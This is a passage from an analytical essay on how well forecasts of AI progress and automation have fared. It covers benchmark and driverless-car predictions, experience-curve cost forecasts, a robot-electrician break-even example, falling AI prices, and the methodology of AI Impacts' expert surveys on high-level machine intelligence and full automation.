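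The Riemann hypothesis is also one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* reports that both the experts and the superforecasters on its LEAP panel gave about a 20% chance that AI would solve one of these problems, or substantially help to, by 2030. Dan Mayland, the superforecaster in the title, gave 40%. He relied heavily on a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in early 2025 that the company might be a year and a half from a solution. A rival company reached a solution a little under two years after that remark.

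Mayland gave only 2% for 2027 because he had noticed that the Clay Institute will not accept a solution until at least two years after publication. He will almost certainly get an excellent Brier score for this forecast, even though the proof already exists. The forecast was a good answer to the question as worded, but it would mislead someone who wants to know when the mathematics became feasible. Even the 2030 question could resolve as "no", since the institute took seven years to recognize the only earlier solution.

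Forecasts about programming became outdated even faster. Between November 20 and December 20, 2025, LEAP members answered a survey about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of the problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than expected. A reader pointed out below the article that the test had only 15 problems, so 33% meant five of them. Earlier models had solved three between them, so the jump was smaller than it sounds.

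LEAP also forecast time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it completes at a given success rate. When the survey opened on April 20, 2026, the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. The Forecasting Research Institute noted that on May 8, before the survey closed, the research organization METR measured a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. In November, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If the 80% horizon kept to that pace after May, it passed ten hours in November, whereas the median expert had given even odds of it reaching eight hours by 2030.

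The Forecasting Research Institute found the same underestimation among experts and superforecasters in an earlier study of three other benchmarks. But these benchmarks test tasks with answers that a computer can check, and they cover a small part of what office workers do.

### Driverless vehicles

Forecasts of driverless cars were wrong in the opposite direction, predicting progress too early. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) reproduces a list of twenty predictions about self-driving cars that major executives had made by 2017. Eighteen of them gave a date no later than 2025, and none of the eighteen had come true by January 2026. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded iRobot, uses the list to show how strong the hype was, so it may leave out more cautious executives.

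Self-driving cars arrived later than forecast and in a more limited form. Waymo (2026), the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, reported 15 million rides in 2025. Its network covered 14 cities in September 2026, according to Compton's (2026) *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities* says that Waymo had 15 markets by December, and that earlier in the year the company had reported more than 500,000 paid rides a week, up from about 50,000 in May 2024.

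LEAP's experts expected much faster growth than this. They forecast that driverless cars would provide 7.3% of American ride-hailing trips in 2027, up from 0.27% in late 2024. Waymo was giving about 150,000 rides a week at that time, which implies a total market of about 55 million rides a week. Half a million rides a week would be about 0.9% of that market, and 7.3% would be about four million. Mayland forecast 2.2%, based on the simple assumption that the share would double every year. He thought other forecasters had paid too little attention to manufacturing and to regulators in one city after another. The outcome isn't known yet, but his forecast is much closer to the trend so far.

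Waymo's cars also still need some human help. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, stationary Waymos blocked intersections where the traffic lights had gone dark. The company said that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that they sometimes sent requests for a person to confirm what to do, and these requests had piled up. Brooks adds that Waymo pays gig workers about $20 for tasks such as closing a door that a passenger left open.

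### Brooks's scorecard

Brooks is unusual because he published dated predictions and has scored them every year. He made them on January 1, 2018, mostly in the form "no earlier than" a certain year, and has promised to keep reviewing them until 2050. The table shows seven of them, with results from his January scorecard and his July 2026 update, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*.

| Prediction | Date given in 2018 | Position in 2026 |
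|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in a major US city, with free choice of pick-up and drop-off | Not before 2032 | A service much like this ran in San Francisco by 2024, with remote human help |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | Waymo had 15 markets in December |
| The next big thing in AI after deep learning | 2023–2027 | Large language models, in 2023 |
| A conversational agent with long-term context, in use | 2025 | Not achieved, in Brooks's view in January |
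| A laboratory robot that carries a parcel from a van into a house | Not before 2025 | No plausible demonstration by July |
| A laboratory robot that can get around almost any US home | Not before 2026 | No demonstration by July |
| A robot that helps elderly people physically with several tasks | Not before 2028 | No reliable demonstration of even one task by July |

Brooks says that people considered him very pessimistic in 2018, but he now thinks he was a little too optimistic overall, mainly because he expected progress on robots for elderly care and parcel delivery that didn't come. He expected this even though he worked in robotics and was trying not to get carried away.

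However, Brooks's scoring rules favor him. A "no earlier than" prediction counts as correct if the event comes late or never, so a person could get a perfect score by naming distant years. Brooks also gives no probabilities, so nobody can compare his accuracy with that of Metaculus or the surveyed researchers.

The taxi prediction for 2032 is the most awkward case. Brooks concedes that Waymo had a service that "looks and feels like this" eight years early, but he classes the prediction as "hemming and hawing" rather than a mistake because remote staff help the cars. He introduced this category only after such services had appeared. His defense is reasonable if the question is whether machines can do all the work, since the car promised in 2018 needed no such help. But 2032 was a bad forecast of when taxi drivers would face driverless competition.

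### Too slow on cognitive work and too fast on physical work?

These results broadly support the common claim that forecasters have predicted the automation of cognitive work too late and of physical work too early. Frey and Osborne had the order almost backwards when they expected drivers to be automated early and mathematicians late. But there are exceptions for both kinds of work. Among cognitive tasks, researchers were too optimistic about computer games, and Brooks was too optimistic about conversational agents. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, but hospitals were still short of radiologists a decade later. For physical work, Brooks's 2032 forecast for driverless taxis was too late.

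The comparison also mixes different kinds of milestones. A proof has to be found only once, and a benchmark score counts as soon as one model reaches it. The driverless-car forecasts were mostly about products and services, which have to work every day, in traffic, at a price people will pay. In 2015 Google sent a blind man through Austin, Texas, alone in a car with no steering wheel. If one success were enough, as it is for the Riemann hypothesis, driverless cars would have counted as achieved before the executives on Brooks's list missed their dates. If we judged cognitive work by ordinary use, many forecasts about it would also look too optimistic, as Hinton's does.

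This explains only part of the difference. The 2016 survey used one definition of feasibility for all its tasks, and researchers expected laundry folding to become feasible in five and a half years and writing good Python code in ten, but the code came first. Two of Brooks's robot predictions required only a laboratory demonstration, and by his account neither has happened. The sample is small, though. Only three of the survey's 32 tasks needed a robot body, and of those only laundry folding had reached its forecast date when Levermore scored them.

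The record therefore gives a forecaster correcting for this bias reason to bring forward dates for mathematics and programming, but to be suspicious of early dates for robots in homes. Full automation includes both kinds of work and can't come before the slower one is automated, so the early proof of the Riemann hypothesis is not by itself a reason to expect it sooner.

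## How well can the cost of automation be forecast?

A machine that can do a job must also be cheap enough to be worth buying, so forecasting when automation will be economically feasible requires forecasting its cost. The forecast can be for a project, such as fitting out one factory with robots, or for a technology, such as robot arms in general. Planners usually underestimate what a project will cost, while forecasters have often overestimated the future cost of a mass-produced technology because it got cheaper faster than they expected.

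### Two car factories

General Motors opened its Detroit-Hamtramck plant in 1985 as a showcase for automation, with about 260 robots to weld, assemble and paint cars. GM designed the plant to build 60 cars an hour, but the Wall Street Journal reported in May 1986 that it was building only 30 to 35. At half the planned output, the plant's capital cost per car is twice what GM planned, even if the robots cost what it expected.

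GM also ran a plant with Toyota in Fremont, California, that used much simpler equipment. John Krafcik, then a researcher at MIT, found that assembling a car there took about 19 hours of labour, compared with about 31 at GM's older plant in Framingham, Massachusetts. Better organization had saved a lot of labour without many new robots.

Tesla bought the Fremont plant in 2010 and later tried to automate it heavily for the Model 3. In July 2017 its chief executive, Elon Musk, expected to be making 20,000 of the cars a month by December, but Tesla made 2,425 in the entire fourth quarter. It planned to reach 5,000 a week by the end of 2017, but first did so in the last week of June 2018, with the help of an extra assembly line in a tent. It also planned to reach 10,000 a week during 2018, but averaged about 4,700 a week in the final quarter. In April 2018 Musk wrote that excessive automation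 had been a mistake and that "humans are underrated". Some of the delay arose in Nevada, where the automated battery lines were the first bottleneck.

These two failures are famous, so they don't show how common overruns are. Bent Flyvbjerg and Alexander Budzier compared the planned and actual costs of 1,471 IT projects in a 2011 Harvard Business Review article. IT projects resemble automation projects in that much of the work is fitting a system to an existing organization. The average overrun was 27%, but one project in six overran by 200% on average. *How Big Things Get Done*, Flyvbjerg's 2023 book with Dan Gardner, used a larger database and put the average overrun at 73% for IT projects but only 1% for solar power.

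A solar farm consists of the same panel installed thousands of times, so builders can find most problems early and avoid repeating them. Adapting robots to a particular factory is probably closer to an IT project, though neither dataset was about factory robots. A company considering automation should therefore worry more about the chance of a disastrous overrun than about the average overrun.

### What an experience curve predicts

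Forecasts for a whole technology usually start from an experience curve, the regularity that unit cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. In symbols,

C(x) = C₁x^(−b),

where x is the number of units made so far, C₁ is the cost of the first unit and b measures how steeply costs fall. Doubling x multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so the learning rate, or the percentage saved per doubling, is 1 − 2^(−b). If b is 0.32, the learning rate is about 20%. After ten doublings a unit would cost about 11% of what it did at the start.

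The engineer Theodore Wright described this pattern in aircraft manufacturing in 1936, and it is often called Wright's law. Many people still use 20% as a typical learning rate. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, wrote that the early examples behind that figure almost certainly came from a biased sample. They estimated b for 51 products, and their estimates imply learning rates of about 44% for transistors, 23% for solar panels, 13% for aluminium and 5% for wind turbines. Industrial robots were not among the 51 products.

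Some of the estimated learning rates are hard to take literally. The one for milk implies that costs fall by 83% with every doubling of production. Milk production grows so slowly that a doubling takes about a century, so a small annual saving looks like an enormous learning rate. A learning rate can't be used to forecast a date unless the forecaster also knows how fast production will grow.

### How well the curves have done

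In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested experience curves on data for 62 technologies. For every possible starting year, they fitted six different formulas to the data available up to then, forecast costs in later years and compared the forecasts with actual costs. Wright's law gave the best forecasts. A generalized version of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year, was almost as accurate.

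The two laws perform similarly because production of most technologies grows roughly exponentially. If cumulative production doubles every three years, a 20% fall in cost per doubling is a 7% fall per year. More elaborate formulas didn't help. One that combined the two laws fitted past data well, but its forecasts were so bad that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison.

Forecast errors grow quickly with the number of years ahead. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from home solar systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030, they forecast 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents. The expected error was about a factor of two after eleven years and five after twenty-one.

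Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, found that errors for 53 technologies followed a common distribution once they allowed for each technology's volatility and the number of years ahead. Lafond and colleagues extended this to experience curves. The variance of the error in the logarithm of cost is approximately

1.37σ²(τ + τ²/m),

where σ is the size of a typical yearly surprise, τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of yearly changes used to fit the curve. The factor 1.37 allows for surprises that carry over from one year to the next. The τ term comes from new surprises that build up after the forecast. The τ²/m term comes from having estimated the slope wrongly, which does more damage the further the forecaster extends the line.

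For solar panels, σ was 0.145 and Lafond and colleagues had 40 yearly changes. If production keeps growing at its past rate, the formula puts the price ten years later at about 30% of the starting price, with a 95% range of 9% to 97%. So four decades of data on one of the steadiest price declines in any industry are barely enough to rule out no decline over the next ten years. With only five yearly changes and the same σ, the top of the range would be well above the starting price, and forecasters of new kinds of robot are in roughly this position.

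These tests also favored the curves in some ways. Lafond and colleagues gave the forecaster the true figures for later production, which a real forecaster would not have. They took their data from published experience curves and kept only technologies that had improved significantly and whose production was growing, so a technology abandoned because nobody could make it cheaper would be unlikely to appear. They also stress that the link between cumulative production and cost is well established but that its causal direction is not. Making more units may teach firms to cut costs, but lower prices also lead people to buy more.

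### Experts against models

When data are scarce, forecasters often ask experts. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, tested expert and model-based forecasts for six energy technologies. They collected cost ranges that experts had given in past surveys, generated ranges from four models using only data from before each forecast, and checked both against actual costs in 2019, at most ten years after the forecasts.

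The models' 5th-to-95th-percentile ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. The models' central forecasts were also closer for five of the six technologies, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary by CMCC, an Italian climate research centre whose staff took part. The experts' main fault was overconfidence. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) cites other reviews that found the same fault, with actual values falling outside experts' ranges too often.

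Both methods overestimated costs for five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues think government policies and market forces had changed the whole energy sector in ways that past data could not capture. Wind power experts made a similar error. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* describes a 2020 survey in which experts predicted future costs about 50% lower than experts had predicted five years earlier.

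The record of six related technologies over one decade is weak evidence that robots will get cheaper faster than the data suggest, because the sample is small and solar and wind power had enormous public support. Gambhir and colleagues (2021) found that forecasters had underestimated cost reductions for offshore wind but overestimated them for nuclear power. Offshore wind later became more expensive. Clean Air Task Force (2023), an environmental group, attributes cancelled projects in Britain and the United States partly to developers and officials relying too rigidly on particular cost forecasts.

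The difference between large nuclear plants built on site and small solar panels made on a production line may offer a way to forecast costs for machines with little history. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes a method in which experts rate how complex a design is and how much it must be customized for each site, rather than estimating costs, which they do badly. The researchers then assign the design the learning rates of technologies with similar ratings. When they applied this method to solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected ranges overlapped with 83–100% of actual costs.

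A standard robot arm would do fairly well on such a test, but the custom grippers, safety fences, software and engineering that fit it to one factory would do badly. These don't all get cheaper when another manufacturer buys the same arm. In *The structure of technological learning* (2026), forecasts for machines that make hydrogen from water changed materially with assumptions about which parts of a plant share learning, even when the learning rate stayed the same.

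### When does a robot become cheaper than a worker?

Suppose a company sells a robot that can wire houses as fast and as well as an electrician. It costs $500,000 including installation and lasts five years, working 2,000 hours a year, so the purchase costs $50 per hour of work. Upkeep costs 10% of the price each year, or $25 an hour. One person paid $30 an hour supervises five robots, which adds $6 an hour. The total is $81 an hour, ignoring interest and electricity, while the median American electrician earns about $30.

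If the supervisor's $6 stays fixed, the cost of the machine and its upkeep must fall from $75 to $24 an hour. At a 20% learning rate the number of doublings, n, has to satisfy 75 × 0.8ⁿ = 24, so

n = ln(75/24) / ln(1/0.8) ≈ 5.1.

Cumulative robot production would have to reach about 34 times its starting level for the robot to break even. If it doubled every three years, that would take about 15 years. The table shows how changing one assumption at a time changes the answer.

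| Assumption changed | Doublings to break even | Years to break even |
|---|---|---|
| None (20% learning rate) | 5.1 | 15 |
| 25% learning rate | 4.0 | 12 |
| 15% learning rate | 7.0 | 21 |
| 10% learning rate | 10.8 | 32 |
| One supervisor for every two robots | 7.2 | 22 |
| Robot works at half an electrician's speed | 9.5 | 29 |
| Robot works 4,000 hours a year for the same price and annual upkeep | 2.0 | 6 |
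| Installed cost overruns by 27% | 6.2 | 19 |
| Installed cost overruns by 200% | 10.0 | 30 |

An error of five percentage points in the learning rate moves the date by about three to six years. That error is modest, since the rates estimated by Lafond and colleagues differ by tens of points from one technology to another. The robot's speed and working hours affect the date even more, and an experience curve for robot prices covers neither. A forecaster who knew the learning rate exactly could still miss the date by about nine years by assuming that the robot would work one shift when it would actually work two.

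The last two rows use the overruns that Flyvbjerg and Budzier found for IT projects. An average overrun offsets slightly more than one doubling, or about three years of progress, and the larger overrun found in one project in six offsets almost five doublings. If robot installations had similar overruns, some firms would find automation worthwhile long before others that bought the same robot.

The example also assumes that everything in the $500,000 falls in price at the same rate. Suppose half of it pays for engineering and installation at each site and never gets cheaper. That half alone costs $25 an hour, or $31 with supervision. The robot would then never break even at a wage of $30, even if the hardware and upkeep were free. It could still become worthwhile if wages rose or engineers found a cheaper way to install it.

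The three-year doubling time is also an assumption, and probably the weakest one. Few people would buy a robot that costs $81 an hour to do $30 work, so sales might never grow enough to make it cheaper. Producers would need customers who get more from the robot than a typical employer would, perhaps in places where sending a person is dangerous or very expensive. Governments could also subsidize the early machines, as they did with solar panels.

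### What computer vision shows about cost

In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) tried to make a similar comparison for real computer vision tasks across an economy. They produced the earlier estimate that tasks accounting for 23% of the pay for vision work were worth automating. Their model combined the pay for each task with the performance the task requires and the cost of a system that reaches it. A bakery, for example, might be able to use a camera to check its ingredients, but the system could cost more than the pay for the few minutes of work it would save each day.

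According to Brookings, the model implies two phases. Firms first automate the tasks that are already worth automating, which causes significant disruption. Progress then slows because automating the remaining tasks requires large cost reductions or new business models, such as a supplier selling one system to many firms. Neil Thompson, one of the researchers, told the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy that even if costs fell by 20% a year, automating vision tasks would take decades to become economical for firms.

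This is a 20% fall per year, which is much faster than the 20% per doubling in the robot example. Even so, a cost takes about ten years to fall tenfold and 21 years to fall a hundredfold. If a system would cost a small firm a hundred times what it would save in wages, the cost would therefore take about two decades to fall to the level of the savings.

Li and colleagues (2026) studied how much of each task a firm should automate, not just whether to automate it. They identified 420 vision tasks in 263 occupations and surveyed 3,778 people who knew the work about how accurate a system would need to be. They measured experimentally how accuracy improved with more data, more training and larger models. To convert accuracy into hours saved, they estimated how much uncertainty the system would leave for a person to resolve. They found that it was often worth automating most of a simple task with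 few parts, but a smaller share of a complex one.

The newer study's estimate of 11% for a single firm is lower than the earlier 23%, but the study used new experiments, a new survey and a different definition of the firm's choice. The difference is better read as a sign of how much such estimates depend on the model than as evidence that automation became less attractive between 2024 and 2026. Neither figure records what firms did, so neither has a track record like that of experience curves.

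Li and colleagues also argue that partial automation is often the long-run outcome, not just a stage on the way to full automation. Their argument is strong for a given set of costs but weaker as a prediction about later decades, when a supplier with millions of users might find even near-perfect accuracy worth paying for.

### Thirteen times cheaper every year

AI is getting cheaper much faster than any rate assumed above. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) report that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. Their organization, Epoch AI, tracked the cheapest way to reach fixed scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. In less than 18 months from January 2025, the cost of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, fell from about 30 cents a question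 to 0.04 cents.

The price of reaching a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, at about 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that this is because companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. A forecaster who extends the first year's rate will therefore greatly overestimate how far the price will have fallen by the third year.

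At 13-fold a year, a hundredfold reduction takes less than two years, compared with 21 years at 20% a year. The faster rate would greatly change the results for computer vision if it applied to the whole cost of a system. But a firm also has to pay people to collect and label its own images, connect the system to its equipment and check the results, and these costs do not fall with the price of running a model. If running the model accounts for a tenth of the total cost, then even free use of the model would reduce the total by only a tenth.

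Prices also fall at different rates depending on what we compare. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates that the price of a token, the small unit of text by which companies charge for AI, fell by about 40% a year across the whole market between January 2025 and July 2026, holding quality constant. The 95% range was roughly 10% to 59%, and the price did not fall in the last six months. The data on the price of a completed task did not establish any decline. Those data covered only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch's list of the cheapest, so they don't refute the 13-fold figure.

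Epoch's measure suits a firm with a fixed task that an older or smaller model can already do, because the firm can keep switching to the cheapest model that can do it. A firm that needs the newest model for difficult work may see little saving. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that the cost of running benchmarks had stayed flat or risen even though the price of any given level of performance was falling. Prices may also have fallen faster than AI companies' costs because, as a reader of Roodman and Bye's article pointed out, investors are covering large losses at these companies.

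None of this makes gearboxes cheaper. A company can improve a model once and serve the new version to every customer, but it has to build each robot from metal, magnets and motors, then ship and maintain it. By Roodman and Bye's comparison, the price of AI has fallen 18 times as fast as that of lithium batteries, which are among the great successes of mass production. If this compares logarithmic rates, batteries got about 13% cheaper each year.

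Suppose the wiring robot also needed $5 of computing an hour. A 13-fold fall in the price of computing would reduce that to 38 cents within a year, but the robot would still cost more than $81. Better AI could help much more by changing the other assumptions. If software doubled the speed of a robot that works at half an electrician's pace, the robot would break even about 14 years sooner. Software that could plan its own installation would reduce the one cost that otherwise might never fall. Both would be gains in what AI can do, and we can't use the falling price of a fixed benchmark score to predict when they will come.

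## When do surveyed experts expect full automation to be feasible?

In December 2024, AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2042 and of full automation of labor (FAOL) by 2098. This was the group's fourth survey, and it published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published in six leading AI venues in 2023. Of these, 2,052 replied, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake.

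| Survey | Researchers | Even odds of HLMI | Even odds of FAOL | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The HLMI date barely moved between 2016 and 2022, then fell by 13 years in little more than a year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. Grace and colleagues also invited researchers from six venues in 2023, up from two, but those from the new venues gave similar answers to those from the old ones, so the wider pool doesn't explain the fall. The FAOL date has been much less steady, moving later by 28 years between 2016 and 2022 and then earlier by 48 years by 2023.

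### How AI Impacts gets a date

Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, such as 10% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2080. For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, which gave them that person's probability for every year. They then averaged the probabilities across all N respondents, one year at a time:

F(t) = (1/N) Σ Fᵢ(t),

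where Fᵢ(t) is respondent i's probability that the milestone arrives by year t. The published date is the year in which F reaches 50%. It is possible that no respondent named that year.

People with strong feelings about AI might be more likely to reply than others. To limit this bias, AI Impacts pays respondents about $50 each and keeps its invitations vague. In 2023, it told invitees only that the survey was about "the future of AI progress", according to its *FAQ*. About 15% of the people invited that year took part, compared with 10% in 2024.

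The known gaps in the sample probably make the HLMI dates slightly too late. In 2023, researchers with a first degree from Asia were less likely to reply than others, and those who did reply expected HLMI about 11 years sooner. AI Impacts also thinks staff at the leading AI companies are underrepresented, because these companies now publish less in the venues it samples from.

### Why would every job take longer than every task?

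Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job, and FAOL should come no later than HLMI. Grace and colleagues asked separate random groups the two questions, so individual researchers weren't contradicting themselves. But forecasts from two large random samples of the same profession shouldn't be 69 years apart if both groups understood the questions in the same way.

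One possible explanation is that Grace and colleagues told only the HLMI group to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so the FAOL group may have allowed for wars or economic collapse. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reran the 2023 analysis and got a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 but only a 20% chance of FAOL by 2051. If disruption were the only difference between the questions, the chance of avoiding it could be at most 40%, since 0.4 × 50% = 20%. The average researcher would then have had to give at least a 60% chance of a disastrous interruption to science before 2051, which is hard to believe, though a few may have been that pessimistic.

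Another possibility is that "occupations" made people think of physical work and "tasks" did not. Some of the FAOL group's other answers count against this. Grace and colleagues asked them to name an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable. Most often they named one in computing and mathematics (91 answers), followed by the sciences (77), health care (56), management (49) and the arts, media and sport (39). If they had been thinking mainly about the difficulty of building robots, we would expect more of them to have named plumbers and electricians. Researchers in the same survey also expected a machine to be able to wire a new house by about 2040, so physical work alone doesn't seem to explain why the FAOL group's forecast falls in the next century.

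The order of the questions may have mattered more. Before the FAOL group forecast full automation, they forecast dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then for an occupation they had chosen because they expected it to be automated late. Full automation can't come before the last occupation is automated, so they had already set a minimum for their next answer. The HLMI group had no such prompt, and they don't seem to have thought much about the hardest tasks. HLMI requires machines to beat people at every task, including solving long-standing open problems in mathematics. The group's pooled date was 2047, but researchers who were asked about those problems gave even odds of AI solving them by 2050. The FAOL answers might therefore be more carefully considered. A fair test would be to ask the HLMI group to name the hardest task they can think of before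 they give a date.

Finally, the FAOL group may have forecast when machines will replace people in practice, even though the question told them to ignore adoption. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) makes this mistake when it describes FAOL as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment". If specialists can misread the question while writing about it, some respondents probably misread it in a survey that takes about 15 minutes. Grace and colleagues suggested this explanation, and the one about physical work, after testing their questions on people who talked through their answers.

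Question order and misreading look like the best explanations, but nobody has measured how much either contributes. If the FAOL group misread the question and forecast adoption, 2116 is too late a date for feasibility. If instead the order of the questions made them think harder, 2047 may have been too early to reflect what researchers believed.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

A second wording effect affects every date in these surveys. Half of the respondents estimate how many years it will take for a milestone to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened, which AI Impacts calls the fixed-probabilities framing. The other half estimate the probability that the milestone will happen within certain numbers of years, which is the fixed-years framing. The table shows the median answers in 2023, from Adamczewski's reanalysis.

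| Question | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | Not asked |
| Chance within 50 years | Not asked | 10% |

The answers for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) conflict. People asked for a year gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 20 years, while people asked for a probability gave a 30% chance within 20 years and a 50% chance within 40.

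For FAOL, one group's median answer was a 50% chance within 70 years, and the other's was a 10% chance within 50 years. Both could be right only if the chance rose by 40 percentage points between years 50 and 70. The groups roughly agree that the chance reaches 10% at 40 or 50 years, but they disagree about when it reaches higher levels.

Together, the two wording effects are very large. Researchers asked to name a year for HLMI gave it a 90% chance within 50 years (by 2073), while those asked to name a probability for FAOL gave it a 10% chance by the same date, even though the two events are defined almost identically.

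The effect also appears for nearer milestones. For the job of retail salesperson, the median respondent asked for a probability gave a 50% chance by 2043. Only about 15% of respondents asked for the year when the chance would reach 50% named a year after 2043.

One likely reason is that people asked for a year have to name one even if they doubt that the chance will ever reach 90%, while people asked for a probability can answer zero. Some people in the first group got around this by naming absurdly distant dates, so the group's mean answer for a 50% chance of FAOL was about 784,000 years. The question format may also influence people by suggesting which years are worth considering, since a list that stops at 50 years makes 50 years look like a long time.

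Grace and colleagues don't know which framing is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight. Their 2047 date for HLMI, 24 years after the survey, combines an estimate of 17 years from one half of the sample with an estimate of 34 years from the other.

### From three points to a single curve

Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 answers, changing three steps in the calculation to see how much the dates depend on how researchers process the answers.

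He began with the curve fitted to each respondent's answers. Grace and colleagues had used a gamma distribution, which has two adjustable parameters, so it can pass through any two of a respondent's three points but usually misses the third. They chose the curve with the smallest squared errors in probability, which treats a gap of five percentage points as equally bad everywhere on the scale. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. The error is only ten percentage points, but it changes the odds from nine to one to several thousand to one.

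Adamczewski used more flexible curves that pass through all three points. He also tried fitting the gamma curves by log loss,

L = −Σ [p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q)],

where p is the probability the respondent gave and q is the probability on the fitted curve. This penalizes an error near 0% or 100% much more heavily than squared error does. Neither change made much difference to the pooled result, since most of the original fits were acceptable.

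The choice between mean and median mattered far more. Suppose three researchers give a milestone a 1%, 5% and 90% chance by 2050. Their mean is 32%, but their median is 5%. Most of the actual answers about FAOL by 2040 or 2060 were very low and a few were high, so the mean was well above the median. For distant dates such as 2500, the mean is below the median because most people are nearly certain of FAOL by then and a minority are doubtful. A median curve therefore starts lower and finishes higher than a mean curve.

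Other averages have drawbacks. The mean of the dates is useless when a few respondents give enormous numbers. Some forecasting researchers recommend the geometric mean of the odds, which gives extreme answers more weight. It turns forecasts of 1% and 10% into 3.2%, and forecasts of 0.1% and 10% into 1.0%, while the ordinary mean is about 5% in both cases. But a single answer of 0% makes the geometric mean zero regardless of the other answers, and many respondents gave 0% or 100%. Adamczewski chose the median mainly for convenience, and he rates his confidence that it improves on the mean as "very low".

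Lastly, he treated HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of one question and merged the answers. More people had answered the HLMI question, so he resampled the FAOL answers to give each question equal weight.

| Curve for the 2023 survey | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions merged, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

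His rerun of the original method gives 2110 for FAOL, six years earlier than the published date. The FAOL curve is also very flat, taking 59 years to climb from 20% to 50% and another 733 to reach 80%. On a curve this flat, a small change in opinion moves the 50% date by decades, which helps explain why the FAOL date has changed so much between surveys.

Merging the questions keeps people from quoting whichever date they like. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cite the 2023 survey and found seven that gave a date for either milestone. Six gave only the HLMI date, one gave both, and none gave only the later FAOL date. AI Impacts also led with the HLMI date in *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022), and conceded that leaving out the FAOL answers made the headline biased.

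But 2073 is a compromise, and if one group misread its question, there is no particular reason to expect the truth to lie halfway between the two answers. The merged curve also looks more certain than it should. It rises from 20% to 80% in 55 years, compared with 79 years for HLMI and almost 800 for FAOL, even though merging conflicting answers adds no knowledge. Using the median instead of the mean tends to narrow the range.

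Adamczewski's most useful change may be showing how far individual researchers disagree. Grace and colleagues had published a confidence interval around the average, which is narrow because the sample is large. The spread of opinion is much wider. The middle half of researchers gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for automation by 2048, and from 25% to 100% for automation by 2103. Many of them seem unaware of this disagreement. When Grace and colleagues asked how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date of HLMI, 44% answered "not much" and only 10% answered "a lot".

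### Forecasts for office work

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) avoids some of these problems by using a narrower milestone, the non-physical AGI defined earlier. In April and May 2026, the institute asked for the chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and for the date if so. The median expert gave an 80% chance. Assuming it happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

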